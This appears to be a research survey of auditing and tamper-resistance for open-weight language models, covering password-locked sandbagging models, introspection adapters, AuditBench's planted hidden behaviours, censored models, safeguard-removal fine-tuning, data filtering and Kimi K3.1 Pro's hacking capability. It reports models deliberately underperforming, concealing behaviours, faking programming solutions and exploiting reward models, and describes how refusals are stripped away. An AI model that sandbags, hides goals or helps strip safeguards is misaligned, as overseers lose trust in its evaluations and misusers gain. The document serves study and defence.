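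The rules then allowed fine-tuning. The auditors trained models on a single correct answer from the test they wanted to check. After this training, the model Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, scored higher than it did with its password. The auditors correctly identified it, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The other underperformer, Oak, held back only on a set of hacking exercises. The auditors ran out of time to set up training for exercises that involve software tools, and training Oak on other subjects did not help. After the game, with the answer known, the researchers trained Oak on one of the hacking exercises and its score rose by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was a poor measure of how much Oak had been holding back.

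Fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models, in one case by 10 points on a difficult science test, and the auditors kept accusing that model of hiding its ability. In tic-tac-toe, an extreme case, most models won nearly every game after training on a single winning one, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. The training had taught them something new, but from the scores alone it seemed to have recovered a hidden skill.

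Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to establish why its score was low. Neither does an attacker, who wants only the ability and so doesn't face the auditors' hardest problem, which is to avoid falsely accusing a model of hiding what it can do.

The auditors also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the underperforming models did not improve, and their scores on most tests fell. According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* and another earlier study had recovered hidden performance this way, but such studies often used training examples much closer to the tests. In Cedar and Oak, at least, refusal and underperformance seem to have been separate changes.

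These results can't establish how often the methods work, because the main game included only two underperforming models, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves when to underperform.

### Adapters that describe hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning on correct answers helps only if the auditor knows which ability to test. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for auditors who don't know what to look for. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, and another added mistakes when a user asked it to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to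 a new model derived from Llama 3.3 70B and ask the model what it has learned.

Let *W* be the weights of the original model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy *i* its behaviour, and *R* the introspection adapter. With the adapter attached, the copy computes with *W* + Δᵢ + *R*. Training leaves *W* and every Δᵢ fixed and adjusts *R* to minimize

average of −log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*; *W* + Δᵢ + *R*)

where *x* is a general question about the model's habits, *yᵢ* is a correct description of copy *i*'s behaviour, and *p* is the probability that the model gives this description. Since *W*, *R* and the kinds of question are the same for every copy, the adapter can succeed only by making the model use the information in Δᵢ. A second round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

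The adapter seems mostly to bring out information that a model can already access. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations at one layer. This alone raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.4 times its original level. With full adapters, the rate for new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 38% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% in the 14-billion-parameter version. Without adapters, it stayed below 10% at every size.

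Unfamiliar kinds of behaviour are a harder test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. A smaller language model acted as the investigator. It could always converse with the model under audit, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

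Shenoy and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompt-only tool, in which another model writes varied openings of documents for the audited model to continue. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each model, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The adapter clearly beat earlier tools that used the model's internals, but it may have had little advantage over a good prompt-only tool.

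The tools that read activations did poorly partly because the investigator misused their output. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool pointed to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Other tools lowered the success rate. One, which changed activations to make models more honest, led them to admit faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22%, compared with 36% for conversation alone. An adapter that answers in plain sentences leaves the investigator less to interpret, which may explain some of its advantage over the activation-reading tools.

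The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the tools succeeded on average 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat conversation alone by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that developed a hidden behaviour by accident.

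The adapter also failed to reveal the objective behind one model's many related behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on an open copy of a model that exploits 52 known biases of reward models, much like the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited with an NLA. They asked the model 100 general questions. With the adapter attached, it admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had picked up without direct training, compared with 2 without the adapter. But its answers never mentioned that it was trying to please a reward model, which was the objective behind all of the behaviours. This may be because the adapter was trained on models with one main behaviour each.

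### False reports

Introspection adapters also produce confident descriptions of behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially common when they attached an adapter to the original Llama model. Many of the reports repeated behaviours from the adapter's training.

The adapter was also worse at reporting behaviours that were already in the original model. When Shenoy and colleagues planted behaviours in a model before using it as the starting point for the procedure, the adapter reported them 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted them afterwards. Introspection adapters are therefore better suited to checking modified versions of a released model than to checking the release itself.

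*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven other planted behaviours. The adapters detected some but missed others entirely, consistently reporting the wrong behaviour instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter found all seven and reported behaviours the model didn't have about half as often. However, it needs the model's fine-tuning data, which an outsider examining a downloaded model often doesn't have.

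All these tests used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) looks for accidental changes instead, such as weaker refusals. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and published, often for unrelated purposes, and measured how each differed from its original on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained adapters to describe these changes. The adapters could also describe changes in models and categories of harm absent from their training. A modified adapter, which handles the original model's activations separately from the changes that fine-tuning made, generally did better than the standard kind. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such reports as a lightweight first check before a full set of tests.

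### What one positive report is worth

False reports matter most when few of the audited models have hidden behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tried an introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak, the two underperforming models from the auditing game, and 33.0% of responses included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance. The rate was 15.8% on AuditBench models, which had other hidden behaviours but did not underperform.

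Suppose that an auditor has 1,000 models and that 100 of them are underperforming. If the auditor asks each model one question, about 33 of the 100 underperformers will produce a positive report. So will about 142 of the other 900. Only 33 of the 175 positive reports are then correct:

probability of underperformance after a positive report = (0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

A positive report therefore raises the probability from 10% to about 19%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A negative report lowers it only to about 8%. The effect depends on how suspicious the auditor was to begin with:

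| Probability before the report | After one positive report | After one negative report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 68% | 44% |

This calculation assumes that the two measured rates would hold for new models, which is doubtful. The 33.0% comes from only two models. The 15.8% comes from models with other kinds of planted misbehaviour, because Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B for comparison. The rate for ordinary models could be higher or lower.

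The scoring was also generous, counting any claim of deliberate underperformance even if the details were wrong, as they usually were. The adapter had been trained on models that failed on one subject unless they received a password, and it tended to describe Cedar and Oak the same way, for example as getting current-events questions wrong without a password. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may have been reacting to something else that these two models share with its training examples.

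Asking the same model more questions would provide less evidence than independent tests would, because an honest model that triggers this false report once will probably trigger it again. Three positive reports in a row would raise the probability from 10% to about 50% only if each answer were independent evidence. Repeated questions give a better estimate of how often the adapter makes the claim about this model, but they don't show why.

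Fine-tuning on one example had already identified Cedar in the original game, so Shenoy and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their adapter provides a signal where existing methods found none. The adapter's advantage is that the auditor doesn't need a correct answer to train on or a particular test in mind.

### Facts that censored models withhold

Test models with planted secrets may be easier to audit than models that conceal things in practice. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies open-weight models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects, evade them or make false statements. They occasionally answer correctly,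 which suggests that they know the facts.

The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects. They had an uncensored OpenAI model answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that recurred, and checked them with a Google model, which left a list of more than 1,500 facts. A language model then judged how many of these facts each censored model stated or contradicted. The scores therefore measure agreement with what an uncensored model usually says, which should be close to the truth on these subjects but is not the same as a historian's judgment.

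The experiments mainly used two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and eight billion parameters. The most effective method that used the weights was fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten answers to each question, this fine-tuning raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so they must already have been in the model.

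Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on examples of honesty did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from disrupting the censorship training rather than from encouraging honesty. Fine-tuning on the same conversations with responses written by DeepSeek, another censored model, made the models' answers less truthful.

Prompt-only methods also worked well. Some of the best results came from showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions, and from having it continue a document instead of replying in a conversation. Fine-tuning clearly led only on the smaller model, where it revealed far more facts than any other method. That model always writes out its reasoning before it answers, which interferes with some prompt-only methods, so the size of this lead may not be typical.

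Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, but only with prompts, because methods that used the weights needed too much computing power. Both prompt-only methods got these models to reveal many more facts. Whether fine-tuning would have recovered more is unknown. None of the methods eliminated false answers in any model.

Earlier researchers had uncovered planted secrets by having a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, but in the two Qwen3 models this made the answers less truthful than asking directly. Sparse autoencoders, which had also helped with planted secrets, revealed little that wasn't already obvious from the text. A method that works well on models with planted secrets may therefore fail on a model that conceals something in practice.

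When asked to judge the accuracy of their own answers, presented as another model's, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes also detected many of the false answers. The researchers had trained the probes on pairs of examples with identical answers, where the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The models evidently retained the information needed to tell a true answer from a false one, even when they answered falsely.

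Censorship is a useful test because disclosure benefits the user. Someone in Europe who runs a Chinese model on their own computer may want accurate history from it, and the audit lets them get facts that the developer tried to withhold. When the concealed knowledge is dangerous, the risk may come from the user who wants it.

### Descriptions, abilities and facts

An introspection adapter usually produces a sentence or two about how a model behaves. An attacker who learns from it that a model underperforms on biology questions knows only that the model may have a hidden ability. The attacker would still have to recover that ability, and could have tried to without the adapter's description. Shenoy and colleagues see no particularly notable harmful uses of their method, which seems reasonable for descriptions of this kind.

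A description could still reveal an exploitable weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had already been trained to comply with harmful requests in code while behaving normally in plain language. The adapter's reports identified the hidden compliance at least once in seven of the nine models but never mentioned the code. A reader would have learned that the safeguard had failed, which would be enough for the owner to withdraw the model, but not how to exploit the failure.

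Fine-tuning for abilities or honesty recovers the concealed ability or information itself. It closely resembles the fine-tuning that removes refusals, because in both cases someone trains a finished model on examples of the desired response, often through a small adapter, and the model then gives responses it previously withheld. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, and describe their own experiments as similar. The main difference is that they themselves had hidden the abilities and knew how much there was to find.

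Audit tools are sometimes the same modified models that worry safety researchers in other settings. In one of the audit methods they tested, Casademunt and colleagues downloaded versions of the Qwen3 models whose refusals someone else had already removed. They expected these versions to do best on questions that the original models always refuse, but their test favoured questions that the models sometimes answered falsely.

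Niyigaba and colleagues tested knowledge closer to real hazards. They told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform and gave it the WMDP test. It scored 14.5%, so far below chance that it had probably recognized some of the right answers and avoided them. They then trained an adapter on correct answers to MMLU questions, and the WMDP score rose to 58%. As with the censored facts, the training examples did not have to cover the subject the model was concealing. This recovery would be no use to an attacker, because the model was underperforming only on instructions in its prompt, which anyone running it could have deleted.

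## Can a model be released so that these tools find nothing?

Developers can protect an open-weight model against tampering in two ways. They can train the finished model so that fine-tuning recovers little from it, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that there is little to recover. Outside testers have quickly broken most models trained to resist tampering. Leaving material out has worked much better, but the best evidence comes from small models and biology. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed data on cyberattacks from the later training of a much larger model, the model still developed most of its hacking ability.

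Neither approach can protect a model against every attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. The effort needed to deter attackers depends on who they are. A defence that takes a week of expert work to undo would stop most casual misusers but hardly delay a government.

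### Training against a simulated attack

While ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it behaves well as released, tamper-resistant training aims for a model that still behaves well after someone has tried to undo its safeguards. In one common version, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training, for example with a short round of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how much unwanted behaviour comes back. After each attack, the developer changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.

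Let θ be the model's weights and *A*(θ) the weights after attack *A*. Let *H* measure harmful behaviour and *C* the loss of ordinary ability. Ordinary safety training looks for weights that make *H*(θ) + λ*C*(θ) small, where λ sets how much weight the developer gives to ordinary ability. Tamper-resistant training instead minimizes

average of *H*(*A*(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ*C*(θ)

The average includes only attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and an attacker can use a different one. The two terms can also conflict, because changes that make a model hard to retrain may damage its existing abilities. TAR, a well-known method of this kind, resisted tampering best in Che and colleagues' comparison but left its model barely able to write a useful answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using TAR in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe it as compute-intensive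 and delicate, and cite two earlier studies in which it held up poorly against fine-tuning and harmed unrelated abilities.

Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which reports that the best defences of this kind last several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. If a developer expects a defence to last 10,000 steps and it fails after 300, the attacker needs only 3% of the computing the developer had counted on.

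This can happen even when developers are honest. A fine-tuning attack involves many choices, and an attack that fails with the first set of choices may succeed with the tenth. A developer who tries a few sets and sees the model resist them has learned little about whether it would resist an attacker who keeps trying. Researchers also test defences with different attacks and measures of harm, which makes it hard to tell which of two defences is stronger.

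### Nine kinds of tampering, 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could test every model against the same attacks. Their main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to resist attack, including one trained with TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights those teams had published instead of repeating the training, so the results can't be due to errors in reproducing the defences.

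The nine kinds of tampering include harmless fine-tuning that might weaken safeguards by accident, several forms of deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and changes to activations. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An automated evaluator scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

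Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack, including those of all five models with added defences. The researchers required the attacks to preserve most of each model's general ability. When they dropped this requirement, the scores rose further, but some of the resulting models were too damaged to give practical help. A careless test can therefore make a defence look worse than it is, as well as better.

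These are worst-case scores. A defence that fails against one of nine attacks might still be worth having if it stops the other eight, because an attacker would have to search for longer. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues report an average over the malicious attacks. They found no simple rule for choosing a more tamper-resistant model. The training that turns a raw model into a chatbot seemed to affect tamper resistance in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

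TamperBench mainly measures whether a model still refuses, and gives less evidence about what the model knows. A model could comply with a harmful request and give a specific, convincing answer that is wrong. The experiments also did not focus on models that had never learned the dangerous material, though Hossain and colleagues say researchers could test such models the same way.

### A defence that gives wrong answers

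In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. He trains the model to behave normally as released but, once its refusals are removed, to answer hazardous requests with convincing text that gets something essential wrong. An attacker who can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones would be taking a big risk by acting on any of them.

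The difficult part is making a model behave differently before and after an attack. Russinovich showed that this is possible using a harmless string of text, which he trained Qwen3-14B to produce in reply to certain prompts. When he trained the model normally, the string appeared in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% afterwards. When he simulated the attack during training, the attack became the trigger for the string, which appeared in 0.55% of replies before the attack and 99.98% afterwards.

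He then trained eight models from five families to give false answers on chemical and biological hazards, and ran a new attack on each. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. Another language model judged that between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw. Undefended models make such mistakes too, but the defended ones made them 27 to 84 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

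At the lower end of that range, the judge found no flaw in about half the answers. Repeated attempts can also yield a correct answer. Without outside knowledge, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests to Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more with some other models. When he assumed an attacker who could check every important detail, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. Russinovich excludes attackers who already have verified information of their own, and he says the method is not a universal barrier.

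The defence also works only for a model's first release, because an attacker can use the original version if it is already public. Russinovich acknowledges that a false answer about a hazardous procedure isn't necessarily safe, so a developer would need to supervise the falsehoods more closely than he did.

A defence like this could also mislead auditors. An auditor who removed a model's refusals to find out what it knew would get the same false answers as an attacker, and might report that the model was less capable than it is. The model would still have the knowledge, since Russinovich deliberately avoids unlearning and uses WMDP to check that the model can still recognize correct answers. A developer who used this method would have to tell the auditors about it or give them the original model.

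### A defence against relearning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to make a model slow to learn a forbidden subject, whether or not it ever knew that subject. They first checked whether existing unlearning methods do this. They trained a small Qwen model on facts about invented authors but withheld everything about 20 of them. They applied unlearning methods to some of the withheld facts, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same 20 authors.

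RMU and NPO both lowered the model's starting score on a measure of how readily it reproduced the facts, but neither prevented it from learning them afterwards. With learning, the score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 in the model treated with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 in the model treated with NPO.

The reason lies in the gradient, which determines how fine-tuning changes the weights. For one small step of fine-tuning, and under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that

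gain in forbidden ability ≤ η*L*‖*g*‖ + a much smaller term

where η is the size of the step, *L* limits how quickly the ability can change as the weights change, and ‖*g*‖ is the size of the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden subject. Most unlearning methods reduce the ability itself and do nothing about ‖*g*‖. Gradient sealing reduces ‖*g*‖.

The method uses a property of the units inside many language models. A typical unit passes on a positive input and turns a strongly negative one into roughly zero. Inputs of −10 and −11 both produce almost nothing, so a small change to such an input barely changes the output, and the gradient through the unit is close to zero. The developer teaches the forbidden subject to a disposable copy of the model to find the units that respond most, then trains the real model so that the inputs to those units are strongly negative whenever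 it processes text about the subject.

In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues identified the 10% of units in each layer that they expected to matter most and prevented fine-tuning from acting through them. The model learned 24% less than under ordinary fine-tuning, and blocking random units had a weaker effect. These units therefore matter, but about three quarters of the learning took place without them. The finished method resisted relearning better than existing unlearning methods, both on WMDP and on invented authors. However, the proof covers only a single small step, and an attacker can take thousands.

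TamperBench's published comparison includes neither gradient sealing nor *Fool's Gold*, and the people who designed the defences ran all the tests described above. RMU also looked strong when only its designers had tested it. Russinovich at least attacked his own method in several ways and reported where it failed, which gives outside testers a better starting point than a single favourable score would.

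### Models that never learned the biology

The alternative is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the missing texts. Most unlearning studies lack this comparison, which is expensive because it requires training whole models.

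The filter had two stages. A quick search first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and skipped the second stage. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering the whole collection took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and the second stage used 0.83% of the computing needed to train the main model.

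The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document the word search had flagged, without further review. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and Casper and colleagues note that this discarded many harmless documents. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in the model's unrelated abilities.

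They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on texts related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or word fragments. At a typical three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject throughout, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected by the leading methods applied after training.

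This fits with the experiments on unlearning. An unlearned model often recovers the removed knowledge after only a little further training, but a filtered model never had that knowledge and has to learn it all from the new texts. Unlearning methods try to produce a model like the filtered one, apart from whatever slips past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly to help other researchers study unlearning.

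These results may overstate the effect of filtering. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, which by the earlier estimate means that it could answer about a third of them without guessing. Filtering therefore had much less to prevent than it would in a leading model. The list of suspicious words also came from the collection of biology texts that accompanies WMDP, so the filter may have been better matched to this test than to dangerous biology in general. And 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train these models.

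Filtering protected the models much less when they were given a text containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous material, helped here because it doesn't depend on what the model has memorized. (Che and colleagues tested the same method under the name representation rerouting.) Using both gave better protection than either alone against some attacks, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested held when an attacker could both fine-tune the model and supply it with texts.

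### Why filtering may have failed in gpt-oss

However, Wallace and colleagues ran the malicious fine-tuning tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release and, according to Casper and colleagues, found that filtering its training data had been ineffective.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Developers rarely publish enough detail to compare methods, and often leave out how much data they removed and how much computing they used for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues could discard one document in twelve because they weren't trying to build a competitive product. A company competing for customers has more reason to keep borderline texts, especially in a field as useful as biology.

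Filtering could also be less effective for larger models. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they need more thorough filtering. If they do, removing 95% of the relevant texts might be enough for a small model but not for a large one, which could learn from the remaining 5%. A developer might not discover this until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

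Protection also depends on what is filtered out of the training data. In Casper and colleagues' reading of the evidence, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection. They don't see the same effect for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Tendencies are probably harder to filter out because a model can learn to be rude from a handful of examples, while learning virology takes many facts. The result for narrow topics is harder to explain, but a model that knows the surrounding field may be able to work out much of what is missing.

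Filtering also does not protect models that are already trained. Russinovich gives this as one reason for developing a defence that a company can add just before release.

### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI provided the largest published example in October 2026, when it announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

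Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this extra training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model has to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, under controlled conditions. A model passes a task if it succeeds within three attempts. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

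| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 47.7 points with the removal and would have raised it by 57.2 points without it, so the removal prevented about 17% of the increase. The result looks better if we count failures, since the released model fails on 19% of the tasks and the version without the removal fails on 9.5%. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%. By any of these measures, though, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

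Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad programming data. That seems mostly right, although the security exercises in the reinforcement learning are fairly direct training. The large increase that remained after those exercises were removed is better evidence for the claim. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, write a program and correct it when it fails, all of which it learns from ordinary software work.

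But the experiment can't show how much of the ability comes from general skill. Moonshot removed security data only from the later training, and Kimi K3 already solved a third of the tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, published a similar score of 32% for Kimi K3 on a different test, ExploitBench, and ranked it above the most capable open-weight model of June 2026. So K3.1 Pro started with considerable security knowledge, and the extra training may have taught it to use that knowledge better. Some security material may also have survived the filter because it is mixed in with so much other writing about code. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train a large model from scratch without any security data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology on a small scale.

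The test also provides the source code and a short hint for each task, so a model doesn't have to remember much about a particular flaw. Similarly, a filtered biology model doesn't have to remember an answer that is in the text it has been given. Filtering removes facts more easily than it removes the ability to reason about provided text, and hacking depends heavily on that ability.

In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that open models help more organizations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model without the removal, but the released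 version scored lower. Moonshot's argument about the frontier is one about marginal risk, and it would no longer be convincing if someone could cheaply restore the missing 9.5 points.

Nobody seems to have published a test of that. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, and doesn't show how it would perform after someone fine-tuned it on security material. The main outside test so far examined a different safeguard, the model's refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model almost always refuses direct requests for help with an attack, but that its refusals are easy to get around. The missing test is more important because, once a user has bypassed the refusals, only the model's remaining ability limits what they can get from it.

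The size of the model offers some protection for now. Casademunt and colleagues couldn't afford to fine-tune the largest Chinese models in their study of censorship, and few people could fine-tune K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters. A criminal group with modest funds may have to use it as released, but a state or a large company would not. Moonshot can best measure what they could recover, because it trained a version without the removal and can compare that version with a fine-tuned copy of the released model. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning closed the 9.5-point gap, the removal would barely delay a capable attacker. If closing it took as much training as Moonshot's own, the removal would be a real obstacle, though the attacker would still start with a model that solves four tasks in five.

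## How much do public audit tools add to what an attacker already has?

Someone who misuses a downloaded model may have benefited from the release itself, from safeguards that were easy to remove, and from a tool that an auditor published. Government agencies have measured what released models can do, and researchers have measured the effect of removing their safeguards. The evidence on published audit tools is mostly indirect, but it suggests that they have added little so far, at least for models protected mainly by refusal training.

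### Three separate risks

Let *H*₀ be the expected harm if a developer keeps a model's weights private, and *H*₁ the expected harm if it releases them with safeguards that nobody can remove. Let *H*₂ be the harm if people can remove the safeguards with methods they already have, and *H*₃ the harm once someone also publishes a new audit tool. The total added harm is

*H*₃ − *H*₀ = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + (*H*₃ − *H*₂)

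The terms on the right are the risk from releasing the weights, the risk from a removable safeguard, and the further risk from publishing the tool.

Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud, and 10 would succeed without a particular open-weight model. If the developer released the model with permanent safeguards, 15 would succeed. Because the safeguards are easy to remove, 60 succeed, and a new audit tool raises the number to 62. The release then accounts for 5 extra successes, the weak safeguards for 45 and the tool for 2. Someone who compared the number of successes before the release with the number after the tool came out would count 52 extra, and might blame the tool for all of them.

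The last term can also be negative, because a public tool that helps developers find a weakness before their next release may prevent more harm in that release than it causes elsewhere.

*H*₁ is hypothetical, because nobody has built safeguards that can't be removed. Tests of a model as its developer released it come closest to estimating *H*₁, although they measure ability rather than harm.

### What open models can do as released

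Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on June 16, 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, finished testing it about three weeks later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

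One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These scores understate what the release of GLM-5.2 gave attackers. CAISI switched off the safeguards that providers place around the closed models so it could measure the models' full abilities, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on.

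*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures in months how far open models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

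AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards rarely interfered. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model it matched.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot made its weights public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, the model never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with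 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. But an attacker doesn't need every attempt to work, and at a true rate of 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

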